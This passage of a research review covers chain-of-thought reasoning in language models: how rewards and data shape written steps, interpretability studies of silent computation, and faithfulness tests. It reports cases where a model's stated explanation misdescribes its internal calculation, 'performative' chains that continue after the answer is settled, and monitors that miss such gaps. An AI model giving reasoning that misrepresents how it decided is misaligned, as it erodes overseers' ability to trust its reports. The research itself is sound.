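In a simpler version, where the relevant variables form a single chain, the researchers used a language model to classify 100 correct solutions from the trained Qwen model. It classified 98 as first tracing the chain back from the target variable and then calculating the values forward. Nobody had prescribed this orderly, readable procedure during reinforcement learning, but it is the usual way to solve such equations, and the Qwen model had already learned from a great deal of text. So the 98 solutions don't by themselves show that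 the rewards produced the procedure.

### Selection, combination and discovery

The evidence suggests that the model partly finds the steps and is partly given them. Outcome rewards can select one decomposition from several that the model already uses occasionally, or turn a weak preference into a reliable procedure that works on longer problems. Nobody labels the individual steps in either case, so the final chain isn't simply a copy of a teacher's demonstrations. But in these studies, the useful steps or the tendency to take them were already present in the pretraining text, built-in operations or starting weights before the rewards began.

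In larger models, reinforcement learning may do more than select solutions the model can already produce, though the evidence is mixed. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* cites Yue and colleagues (2025), who found that this training often improved accuracy when a model had only a few attempts at each problem, but that the model before this training often did better with many attempts. This suggests that training made existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones. The paper also cites reports by Yuan and colleagues (2025) and Wu and colleagues (2025) that models learned to combine skills from pretraining. It remains unclear how far models can learn completely new skills.

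Learning a new combination of known operations could reasonably count as discovering a decomposition. Someone who knows XOR but has never computed a parity still has to find out that repeated XORs compute it. To show that a large model has made such a discovery, researchers would first need to know that its training text contained no worked solutions of that kind. This is hard to check for common mathematics, but it would be easier with an invented function or a model whose whole pretraining corpus the researchers control.

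They would also need to sample the original model many times before training it with rewards. If one response in ten thousand already used the decomposition, reinforcement learning could have just made it more common, as it did with the rare long chains for parity. If none did, but the rewarded model used it consistently on new inputs, the case that the model discovered it would be much stronger. The researchers would then have to edit steps in the chain to confirm that the model relied on them. In experiments by He and colleagues, small transformers trained with outcome rewards lost their accuracy when filler replaced their chains, which shows that the models relied on the chains but not where the steps came from.

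Comparing models pretrained on different data could separate the influence of the data from that of the function. One group might be pretrained only on running XORs, another only on trees of pairs, and a third only on individual XORs that never form a parity. All would then receive the same outcome reward on the same parities, starting with short ones. If the first two groups kept their original decompositions, their chains would mainly reflect the pretraining text. If all three ended up using the same decomposition, the reward, the architecture or the function would more likely be the cause. The third group would also show whether a model can assemble a chain that was absent from its pretraining data.

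## Whether the same steps occur inside the model when nothing is written

Studies of rewards and training data can show where written steps come from, but not what a model does when it writes none. The model may go through the same steps in its layers, in which case a chain of thought writes out a calculation that would have happened anyway. It may instead use another method when it writes nothing, in which case the chain describes how the model reaches an answer only when it writes out its steps.

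A model with enough layers could compute parity silently by working through Kim and Suzuki's tree of pairs, one level after another, or it could count the ones. Both methods would give the same answers, so researchers have to examine the model's internal values to tell which one it uses.

### How researchers look inside a model

For every token, each layer of a transformer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a simple function, often a weighted sum, that researchers train to predict some quantity from the hidden state. If a probe recovers the running XOR on new inputs, the hidden state contains that value, though the model may not use it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers suppress or replace part of the hidden state and check whether later values and the answer change as expected.

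Both methods require a guess about what to look for, and attribution graphs help to find candidates. In each layer of a transformer, attention moves information between tokens, and a small network called an MLP then processes each token separately. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing*, build attribution graphs by replacing a language model's MLPs with features that imitate them and are easier to interpret. A feature is inactive most of the time and often corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. For a given prompt, the graph shows which features strengthened or weakened which others on the way to the output.

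In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used 30 million such features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. A graph describes the replacement model, which only approximates the original, and it takes the attention patterns as given. The researchers therefore treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by intervening in the original model. They gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from those.

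### An unwritten step between Dallas and Austin

One prompt asks Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. A person reasoning on paper would write "Texas" before "Austin". Haiku writes "Austin" straight away, but the graph still contains the Texas step. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, features for the word "capital" activate features for naming a capital, and together the Texas and naming features make "Austin" more likely.

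| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | the Texas features weaken, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress the features for naming a capital | the model completes the sentence with something other than a capital |
| Replace the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland | the model answers "Sacramento" |

The swap in the last row is the best evidence. It resembles flipping a token in a running XOR, except that the state being changed was never written out. Haiku gave the answer that follows from the substituted state, so its answer depended on that middle step.

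Lindsey and colleagues found that the two-step route exists alongside a shortcut that doesn't pass through Texas. A written chain that named Texas and then Austin would be true, but it would describe only part of how the model reached the answer.

A medical example shows a similar mixture. The researchers described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, and asked Haiku which other symptom to check for. Haiku suggested visual disturbances. Features for pre-eclampsia, which the prompt didn't name, were active inside the model, along with features for gallbladder and bile-duct disorders. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, Haiku instead suggested decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile-duct disorder. The model represented both diagnoses at once, whereas a doctor writing out the reasoning might consider them one after the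 other.

### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku's method of addition is further from what people write. When it answers 36 + 59 without writing any steps, one group of features estimates the sum by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives a result near 92. Another group uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the sum ends in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

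The researchers then asked Haiku how it got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. But the graph for this conversation contained the same rough-size and last-digit features as before, so Haiku's explanation correctly describes how it found the last digit but not how it found the tens.

Haiku gave this explanation after the answer, so it wasn't a chain of thought and can't have helped to produce 95. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model learning to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learning to add through whatever internal calculation predicted sums correctly. The addition experiment didn't test what happens when Haiku writes the carrying steps before its answer. Later passes could then read the carried 1 from the text, and the model might actually add by carrying.

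The two methods may still share parts. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 is also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. In one citation, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of a journal founded around 1960, which was 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. Since the feature is used in such varied settings, it could plausibly also be used when the model writes the step "6 + 9 = 15".

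A model can also work things out in a different order from the one in which it writes them. In about half of the poems researchers examined, Haiku planned its rhymes, with candidates for the last word of a couplet already active at the line break, before it started the second line. When they activated a different word at that point in 25 poems, the line ended with the new word 70% of the time. Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, also mentions a math example in which Claude settled on the final number first and then worked out steps leading to it.

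### The circuit behind one written step

These examples don't show what happens inside a model as it writes a chain for parity. In *Iteration Head*, Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to write the running parity of up to 32 bits, with every bit counting toward the parity. Many of the models learned a two-layer circuit that the researchers call an iteration head.

In this version of the running example, every bit of the 16-bit string 1010 1101 1010 0100 counts toward the parity. Token 17 marks the end of the input and the running parities start at token 18, so token 21 holds the fourth parity, which is 0. To write the fifth, the first layer's attention finds the end marker at position 17. The model then calculates 21 − 17 + 1 = 5, and the second layer's attention fetches the bit at position 5, which is 1. The last MLP combines this bit with the fourth parity and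 writes 1.

Interventions confirmed that the models used this circuit. Accuracy stayed perfect when the researchers imposed the ideal attention pattern, but fell almost to chance when they removed the attention to the end marker or to the required bit. They also took a model that had learned only to copy its input and retrained only its last MLP on parity. It reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 20 passes over the data, so the circuit has one part that finds the next bit and another that combines it with the result so far.

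This circuit matches the written step closely, but it can't run without the chain, because it reads the previous parity from the text. A model that answers in a single pass needs another method, and Cabannes and colleagues point out that it can add up all the bits and check whether the sum is odd. In their experiments, models with very small hidden states did better at parity without a chain than with one. They think that summing at most 32 bits is easier for such models than calculating the position of the next bit. If so, writing out the steps changes the algorithm from a count to a series of XORs. But this explanation is based on accuracy and on what the architecture can represent, since they didn't trace the circuit in the models without a chain.

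Models that write identical chains can work differently inside. A one-layer transformer also learned to write correct running parities, although an iteration head needs two layers. It may have recounted the 1s for every token. Some two-layer models attended only to every second input position, where the first layer had stored a copy of the neighbouring bit.

### Training that removes the written steps

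Training a model without any written steps gives little reason to expect it to carry out those steps internally. A better test is a model that learned with a written chain of thought and then had to answer without one. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) trained such models in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* by gradually removing the chain.

In their example, 12 × 34, the chain contains the products 48 and 360, with each number's digits in reverse order. The model first learns to write the whole chain followed by the answer, 408. Training then removes tokens from the start of the chain on a fixed schedule until only the question and answer remain. The full experiments removed eight tokens per pass over the data. Removing tokens from the end of the chain worked less well, as did removing them twice as fast.

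| Task | Model | Written chain | Steps gradually removed | Trained without steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-digit × 4-digit multiplication | GPT-2 Small | 100% | 100% | 29% |
| 5-digit × 5-digit multiplication | GPT-2 Small | 100% | 95% | 1% |
| 9-digit × 9-digit multiplication | GPT-2 Small | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| Grade-school word problems | GPT-2 Small | 41% | 30% | 13% |
| Grade-school word problems | Mistral 7B | 68% | 51% | 38% |

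For nine-digit numbers, the written chain had 246 tokens, and the model was about as accurate and 11 times as fast without it. For 11-digit numbers, GPT-2 Small still needed to write some of the chain. When training had removed only part of it, the model solved over 70% of problems at four times the speed.

These results fit the parity experiments in which single-pass models learned from intermediate labels. Deng and colleagues also distinguish between the chain as a guide during training and the chain as a scratchpad afterwards, and they suggest that hidden states can replace the scratchpad. The earlier *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) tried to do this directly by training a second network to predict the hidden states of a model that writes its steps. That method reached only 10% accuracy on five-digit multiplication.

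High accuracy alone doesn't show that a model still performs the steps it used to write. The model also writes the answer digit by digit, starting with the least significant, so it makes several passes and can read its earlier digits.

### What a multiplication model kept

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of such a model. They trained a transformer with two layers and four attention heads per layer on four-digit multiplication, using the same gradual removal, and it reached 100% accuracy. A network of the same size trained only on questions and answers stayed at about 1%, as did a larger 12-layer network.

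For 8331 × 5015, the training chain multiplies 8331 by each digit of the second number and keeps a running sum. The row products are 41,655, 83,310, 0 and 41,655,000. The running sum is 124,965 after both the second and third products, and the final answer is 41,779,965.

Multiplication can also proceed column by column. Each digit of the answer then depends on the products of all the digit pairs that belong in its column, plus the carry from the previous column.

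| Digit of the answer, from the right | Products in the column | Column sum with carry | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1×5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 3×5, 1×1 | 16 | 6 |
| 3 | 3×5, 3×1, 1×0 | 19 | 9 |
| 4 | 8×5, 3×1, 3×0, 1×5 | 49 | 9 |
| 5 | 8×1, 3×0, 3×5 | 27 | 7 |
| 6 | 8×0, 3×5 | 17 | 7 |
| 7 | 8×5 | 41 | 1 |
| 8 | none | 4 | 4 |

The internal calculation follows the columns. In the first layer, each attention head attends to one digit from each number and stores information about that pair at the current token. When the model writes an answer digit, the second layer attends to the earlier tokens that hold the pairs for that column. For the third digit, for example, it collects the pairs 3 and 5, 3 and 1, and 1 and 0, plus the pairs needed for the carry. This attention pattern forms a tree, with pairs of digits at the bottom and the answer digit at the top. A probe could also recover the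 column sum, including its carry, far more accurately from this model's second layer than from the network trained without chains of thought.

The model stores each pair of digits as a point rather than as a written product. The point is a head's output, a weighted sum of two vectors, one for each digit, and its position identifies the pair. When plotted, the points form clusters for one digit, and each cluster contains a smaller copy of the same pattern for the other. In the last layer, the ten digits lie at the corners of a prism with five-sided ends, with the even digits on one end and the odd digits on the other. Six simple wave patterns describe almost all of the variation there.

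The model therefore kept the single-digit products, although the chain had never written them out. The chain listed the four row products, each combining four single-digit products and their carries. Bai and colleagues probed for column sums and didn't report a search for row products, so the model could hold row products in some form too. But its attention groups the digits by column. Danhofer and colleagues expect exposed steps to guide a model toward the correct decomposition. Here the steps made the function learnable, but the model ended up with a different decomposition from the one in its training text.

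Another experiment suggests that the column structure didn't come from the chain. Without a chain, the network learned to predict the first two digits and the last one early, and the third later, but never the four in the middle. Bai and colleagues then added a second training goal, predicting each column sum from the second layer's attention. The network reached 99% accuracy without training on any written steps. It formed a tree similar to that of the network trained with a chain, though one head also attended to all the required digits at once.

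The layout of the input may also matter. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that multiplication seems to require links between distant digits only because the digits are written in a single line. When the digit products are arranged in a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only nearby cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough to multiply. If so, a written chain gives a transformer more successive steps but doesn't fix the layout, and the stored pairs and the tree may partly be a way around it.

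### Steps that never become words

Developers can also keep the steps but let the model carry them out without choosing words. In Coconut, a method Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input, instead of a written token. Each of these vectors is called a continuous thought. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) notes that because such a vector isn't reduced to a single vocabulary entry, it can in principle represent several possible next steps.

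Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, worked out how this could help in searching a graph. Suppose one-way links lead from A to B and C, from B to D, from C to E, and from E to F, and the model has to determine whether A leads to F. If the model writes out its steps, it has to try either B or C first. If it tries B, it reaches a dead end at D and has to go back. A continuous thought can be the sum of the vectors for B and C, which the paper calls a superposition because it holds several candidates at once. The next thought can hold D and E, and the one after that F, so three steps are always enough.

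They prove that a two-layer transformer can search any graph this way in as many steps as the greatest distance between two of its points. For written chains, the best known result takes on the order of n² steps, where n is the number of points. With 100 points and a greatest distance of 10, that is 10 steps versus roughly 10,000, ignoring constant factors. Zhu and colleagues say it is unclear whether fewer written steps would be enough, so the true gap could be smaller.

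In one set of experiments, a two-layer model with continuous thoughts, which are vectors rather than written tokens, outperformed a 12-layer model with a written chain. Although the training data showed only the best path, the vectors came to hold several candidates. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) offers an explanation for a simplified two-layer model. During training, how strongly the model follows any one matching link stays bounded, so it never commits fully to one branch. In this setting, having to write a token changes the algorithm from a search along all branches at once to one that tries them in turn.

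### A written chain and a silent one on the same task

In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) used ProsQA, a set of puzzles built from invented words, to test whether language models search in this way. For example, a model might be told that Rex is a dax, that every dax is a wug and a zug, and that every wug is a blicket. It then has to say whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple. A written chain goes from dax to wug to blicket, and no rule leads on from zug.

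The researchers fine-tuned some models to write the steps and others to use Coconut, which gradually replaces the written steps with continuous thoughts. They then removed the thoughts and checked which answer the Coconut models still favoured.

| Model | Written chain | Coconut | Coconut with its thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 85.3% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2, 135 million | 72.7% | 93.3% | 92.3% |
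| SmolLM2, 360 million | 85.0% | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 98.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The thoughts made almost no difference. To see why, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues translated GPT-2's hidden states at each reasoning position into the words they ranked highest. In the model with a written chain, the correct next word ranked first at the early steps, and the final answer ranked first only at the end. In the Coconut model, the final answer ranked first from the first position onward. The researchers conclude that the Coconut model found the answer in one pass and then copied it to the later positions.

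The Coconut model thus did not follow the written steps one thought at a time or search several paths in its thoughts. It could still have taken a step such as "wug" in its lower layers while reading the question, as Haiku did with Texas, and a reading at the later positions might not show it. Coconut's training may have encouraged the shortcut. According to *SIM-CoT* (2025), Coconut supervises only the answer, while SIM-CoT also supervises each continuous step. Coconut's training therefore does not require the model to use its thoughts for the written steps, or to use them at all.

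Small models trained from scratch on a simplified version of the task behaved differently. A two-layer model got 94.5% right with continuous thoughts and 13.8% without, and its thoughts gave weight to both the correct next step and other possible ones. This supports Zhu and colleagues' account in models without pretraining. In QwQ-32B, a pretrained 32-billion-parameter model, the researchers tried to force a superposition by feeding in weighted mixtures of tokens. Within a few layers, the hidden states were nearly the same as those produced by the most likely token alone. The researchers suspect that pretraining on text teaches a model to commit to one token at a time.

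### Where written and silent steps agree

| Task | Steps a person would write | What happens without them |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing Dallas | Texas, then Austin | Texas, then Austin, alongside a shortcut |
| 36 + 59 | last digits, carry, tens | last digits and rough size in parallel |
| Four-digit multiplication | row products and running sums | pairs of digits and column sums |
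| Invented-word puzzles | one link after another | answer already favoured at the first position |
| Parity | one XOR after another | probably a count, but nobody traced it here |

The model's silent steps match the written ones best on short chains of facts, where there are few other ways to reach the answer. In arithmetic, the two methods share small parts, such as single-digit sums and products, but the silent method combines them differently, so a reader who knows only the written method would often misjudge the silent procedure.

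Five tasks are a small basis for a general claim, and most involve tiny networks or a single commercial model from 2024. The comparisons are also indirect. The puzzle experiment compares models with different training, and the parity and multiplication studies each traced the computation only with written steps or only without them. The equation tests by Brauer and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison, since DeepSeek V3 held the intermediate values internally both with and without written steps.

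Researchers could make this comparison only because all of these problems are short enough for a model to solve without a chain. A single pass has too little depth to carry out the written steps for a long list of A5 operations, so there is no unwritten version to compare them with.

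## Whether the text of a step shows what the step does

In the running-XOR chain, each token has a fixed meaning, so anyone who knows the relevant positions can check it against the input. Reasoning models instead write ordinary sentences, such as "let me check that again", which may begin a check that corrects a wrong answer or may change nothing.

Nwadike and colleagues want researchers to judge reasoning by the validity and faithfulness of the written steps, because the accuracy of the final answer is weak evidence of how a model reached it. A reader can often check whether a step is true, but finding out how it affected the answer usually takes experiments on the model.

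### Measuring how much a step matters

Du and colleagues define a step's importance as the change it makes to the model's chance of reaching its final answer. Let s be the question and all the steps so far, and let a be the next step. V(s) is the probability that the model, continuing from s, ends with the same answer as in its original response. Q(s, a) is the same probability once the model has also written a. The importance of the step, called its advantage in reinforcement learning, is

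A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

The researchers estimated these probabilities by having the model continue 50 times from each point in a response and counting how often it arrived at the original answer. In one response to a geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. Both sentences look like routine checks. The first left the probability unchanged, but the second uncovered a sign error and raised the probability from about 52% to about 94%, an advantage of 0.42.

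The study used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each model answered 30 problems from each of six mathematics benchmarks, ten times per problem. The benchmarks were AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026, AMC 23 (another American competition), MATH500 and the grade-school problems of GSM8K. Most responses came from models with "thinking mode" switched off. These responses were still worked solutions, often with dozens of steps, but were much shorter than the chains that thinking mode produces.

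Estimates from fifty continuations are so noisy that comparing two neighbouring points reliably detects only changes of about 28 percentage points or more. Du and colleagues therefore group neighbouring steps with similar probabilities and look for lasting jumps between the groups. They call a step consequential if they can locate a jump at that exact step and the jump is at least 95% likely to exceed ten percentage points. By this standard, only about 2% of the steps written by the smallest model without thinking mode were consequential. Responses to AIME problems almost always contained at least one such step, while responses to GSM8K problems did so less often.

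The method works best for sudden changes. In simulations where the probability climbed steadily over five steps, it attributed the change to a single step 81% of the time. The researchers estimate that such climbs are uncommon in their data.

Du and colleagues point out that a step can be necessary and still have zero advantage. Suppose a model always writes the running-XOR chain correctly. Every continuation from every point then ends in the right answer, so V and Q are both 1 and each step has an advantage of 0. Each step is still necessary, because flipping any token would change the answer.

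Now suppose the model gets each of the seven steps wrong 10% of the time. It starts with about a 60% chance of a correct answer. A correct first step raises this by less than three points, because six more chances of error remain. If the first six steps are correct, a correct seventh step raises the chance from 90% to 100%. The answer depends on all seven steps in the same way, but their advantages differ because advantage measures how much a step changes the chance of a correct answer, not whether the calculation needs the step.

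### High chances of success from the first step

Du and colleagues also tracked how the chance of a correct answer changed over each response. In some responses, this chance was clearly above 50% at every step, including the first. Thinking mode increased the share of such responses from 24% to 61% for the smallest model. Going from the smallest model to the largest without thinking mode increased it from 25% to 39%. The researchers conclude that thinking and scale help mainly because more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins".

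The measurements suggest that the model is likely to succeed from the first step, but they don't show that it has already solved the problem. The probability of success at that step depends on all the reasoning the model has yet to write. A model that needs 300 steps for a problem, and almost always writes them correctly, has a high probability of success at the start even if it couldn't answer without them. To show that it had already solved the problem, researchers would have to make it answer at once. The measurements also compare long chains with shorter ones, so they can't show what would happen without a chain.

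The result for thinking mode comes from one small model on three of the benchmarks. Du and colleagues also left out its responses with more than 600 steps, about a fifth of the total, because resampling them would have taken too much compute. If the model struggled in most of these responses, the true share is below 61%. The finding does suggest that most of the successes among the responses they kept didn't depend on the model getting lucky partway through.

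By contrast, only 12% of the thinking model's wrong responses were likely, from the first step onward, to end in the wrong answer they eventually gave. In 59%, the probability of that answer rose gradually, and in 24% a single step accounted for at least half of the rise.

A suggestion in the prompt can determine the outcome much earlier. On 100 everyday moral disputes, 58% of the thinking model's responses contained a consequential step. That share fell to 15% when the prompt suggested a verdict.

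### Can a reader find the steps that matter?

Du and colleagues then tested whether the text alone shows which steps are important. They asked language models with up to 32 billion parameters to rate each step. They also trained versions of these models, called critics, on responses in which they had already measured which steps were important.

The score combines the share of flagged steps that are consequential with the share of consequential steps that the judge finds. Random flagging scores about 0.02. Because the labels are estimates, even a perfect judge couldn't score 1. The researchers therefore calculated a noise ceiling by using half of the continuations to predict the labels computed from the other half. The best untrained judge scored about a ninth of this ceiling on the main test set and about a sixth on AMC 23, which the critics had not seen in training.

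Training helped, but mostly with responses that ended in a wrong answer. The table gives results for the main test set.

| Measure | Wrong responses | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the trained critics | 0.28–0.30 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Noise ceiling for the score | about 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |
| Share truly consequential among the 0.5% of steps ranked highest | 55–60% | 8–16% |

Part of this difference may arise because the consequential step in a wrong response is often the one that states the final answer, which is easy to spot. In correct responses, the critics would have to recognise the moment when the model found the solution, and larger critics were hardly better at this than small ones.

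A step's advantage depends on what the model would otherwise have written, which the step doesn't contain, so these low scores don't show that the text misdescribes the reasoning. A mathematician could follow every line of a solution without knowing that the model would have found the sign error anyway. The result is mainly a warning against using a step's wording to decide how much credit it deserves, as some training methods do. Checking whether the step is correct is a separate task.

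### Sentences that set the direction

Some sentences matter because they determine which calculations come next. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied this in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect response to each, averaging 144 sentences per response.

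For each sentence in a chain of thought, researchers generated 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 that started just before it, so that a new sentence replaced the original. They discarded continuations from the second group if the new sentence had the same meaning as the original. They then compared the two groups' final answers to measure how much the original sentence mattered.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first counted four binary digits for each base-16 digit, which gives 20. But the first 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits, so the correct answer is 19. The chance of a correct answer fell over sentences 6 to 12, then rose sharply in sentence 13, when the model started converting the number to decimal. The conversion gave 419,430, which has 19 binary digits. After noting the conflict with 20, the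 model rechecked its work and wrote in sentence 66 that leading zeros don't count.

Sentence 13 contains no result, but it led the model to the calculation that produced one. Across the 20 responses, sentences containing plans or doubts affected the final answer more than sentences containing calculations or recalled facts.

An older test, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces an immediate answer, gives a different ranking. By that measure, calculations matter most, and sentence 13 seems unimportant because the model hasn't done the conversion yet. The two tests measure different things. A calculation supplies a value that the answer needs, while a plan affects whether the model does that calculation at all. In the running-XOR chain, the order of steps is fixed, so every token is a calculation rather than a plan.

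Bogdan and colleagues also blocked the model's attention to one sentence at a time and measured how its predictions for later sentences changed. The results agreed with resampling in 19 of the 20 responses, but only weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.20. For sentences fewer than five apart, the correlation was 0.34.

The ranking of sentence types may not hold for other models. In the smallest Qwen3 model with thinking mode on, Du and colleagues found that calculations and expressions of doubt were among the steps that most often affected the outcome in correct responses. A weaker model makes more arithmetic mistakes, so it may be harder to predict whether a calculation will succeed. The two studies also define importance differently. Bogdan and colleagues count any change in the distribution of answers, while the advantage measure used by Du and colleagues counts only movement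 toward or away from one answer.

### Answers present before the text states them

Resampling shows how a step changes what the model is likely to do, but not whether its answer is already settled. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examines the latter in DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion). It calls a chain performative if the model is already internally confident of its final answer but keeps generating text that reads as if the answer were still undecided.

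The researchers predicted the model's final answer from partial chains in three ways. A probe used the hidden states of all the tokens so far. Forced answering made the model choose an option immediately. A separate language model, the monitor, read the text so far and identified the answer the reasoning had reached, if any. A chain is performative if the probe or forced answering predicts the final answer well before the monitor does.

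The researchers used two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions that often need several steps. On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final choice well from the beginning, but the monitor did so only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

The table shows how much the monitor's rate of improvement along the chain differed from each other method's. A value near 0 means the two improved at about the same pace.

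| Model | Questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS | MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS | GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Difficulty had a large effect on DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller one on GPT-OSS, whose text still diverged from its internal state on hard questions. Smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs showed a smaller gap on MMLU-Redux than the full model, especially in the first half of the chain. A small model may have to work through a question that a large model can answer from recall.

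Two of DeepSeek-R1's responses show the difference. One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave the final answer more than 90% probability before the model wrote anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probability hardly changed. The other question asked what a line of code prints in Python 3. The model first reasoned about Python 2, and the probe reached 90% for the Python 2 answer. At step 38 the model considered Python 3, noticed that the two versions differ and changed its answer. The probe's prediction changed at about the same time.

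The Python example also shows that the text written after an early confident reading can still be useful. At 90%, the probe's reading was similar in both responses, but in one of them the model went on to correct a mistake, and a reader can tell which only from the rest of the chain. If DeepSeek-R1 had stopped as soon as the probe reached 95%, it would have kept 97% of its accuracy on MMLU-Redux and written 68% fewer tokens, so most of the later text was unnecessary for the answers, though some of it prevented errors.

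The text isn't necessarily false if the model settles on an answer early, either. Someone who expects the answer to be B may still go through the other options to check. The text would mislead only a reader who assumes the order of the sentences shows when the model decided.

Sentences that express doubt are somewhat informative about the model's internal state. Boppana and colleagues found that reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking made up 2.0% of steps in confident MMLU-Redux responses, where the probe stayed above 90% throughout, and 4.5% in the rest. The timing of these sentences is less reliable. In DeepSeek-R1's MMLU-Redux responses, reconsiderations tended to follow changes in the probe, while in GPT-OSS's responses they tended to come before the changes. The pattern also varied with the number of steps the researchers allowed between the two events.

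### Agreement at each step

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with nine models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and seven benchmarks. At the end of each step, they translated the hidden state into probabilities for the next token and counted the model as committed if the correct answer had a probability above 30%. They also checked whether the correct answer had appeared anywhere in the text so far. They called a step aligned if both conditions held or neither did.

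On average, 61.9% of steps were aligned. Averaging their results over the nine models gives the following figures for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Type of problem | Average alignment | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level science | 78% | 70–81% |
| BBH, shuffled objects | keeping track of swaps | 75% | 51–90% |
| BBH, logical deduction | ordering objects from clues | 72% | 49–87% |
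| PrOntoQA | explicit logical rules | 68% | 50–91% |
| MATH-500 | mathematics | 61% | 53–74% |
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge and reasoning | 52% | 13–92% |
| ProsQA | finding a path through a graph | 27% | 4–37% |

The high figure for GPQA-Diamond fits the results of Boppana and colleagues. But the measure uses the correct answer instead of the one the model eventually gave, so a model that never gets near the correct answer, in its text or internally, counts as aligned at every step. This can inflate the figures for hard questions. Li and colleagues separate correct from incorrect responses to limit this problem.

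On MMLU-Pro, four models scored around 90% and the other five scored at most 25%. The Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters were in the high group, and the one with 14 billion was in the low group. Neither difficulty nor size explains this split, so it may reflect how the method detects answers.

Li and colleagues sorted the mismatches into overlapping categories. In 58.0% of cases, the model continued writing while the internal probability of the answer barely changed. They call these confabulated steps, but say the label describes only this pattern and doesn't rule out some other use for the text. Cutting a chain at such a step gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random one. Part of this advantage is expected, since many of these steps come after the correct answer has become likely. Replacing the text of such steps was a better test, and it changed final accuracy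 by only 0.2 points. Replacing neighbouring or random steps reduced accuracy more.

Training for reasoning changed the mix of mismatches. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, 57.6% of mismatches were confabulated steps and 7.1% were clear disagreements between the internal reading and the text. In the version trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the figures were 37.4% and 28.9%. A monitor designed to spot one kind of mismatch could miss the other.

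Li and colleagues also report that alignment tended to be lower where a chain improved accuracy most, with a correlation of −0.42 over 35 combinations of model and benchmark. This seems to contradict the finding that text and internal state move together on harder questions. But the correlation depends heavily on ProsQA, and the rank correlation isn't statistically significant. ProsQA consists of the invented-word puzzles that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues used to compare written and silent reasoning. Chains help a lot on these puzzles even though alignment is very low, so ProsQA may be an exception. The evidence doesn't yet support a general rule that the most useful chains are the least informative.

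### Comparing a chain with the model's internal activity

A probe for the final answer leaves out most of what a chain contains. Two methods from 2026 are meant to test whether a chain is faithful by comparing all of it with the model's internal activity.

*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a detector called CIE-Scorer. For each sentence, it picks a few tokens that were hard for the model to predict and that would change the sentence or what follows if replaced. It then traces which internal features led to those tokens, using the same kind of attribution graph that Anthropic's researchers used for the Dallas and Austin prompt. A small network compresses each graph into a list of numbers.

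CIE-Scorer arranges these lists into a graph of the whole chain, with one point per sentence. It builds another graph from the model's average hidden state over each sentence, then measures the distance between the two graphs and treats a large distance as a sign of unfaithfulness. On four sets of questions, its accuracy ranged from 69% to 78%, compared with 53% to 74% for a language model that only read the text.

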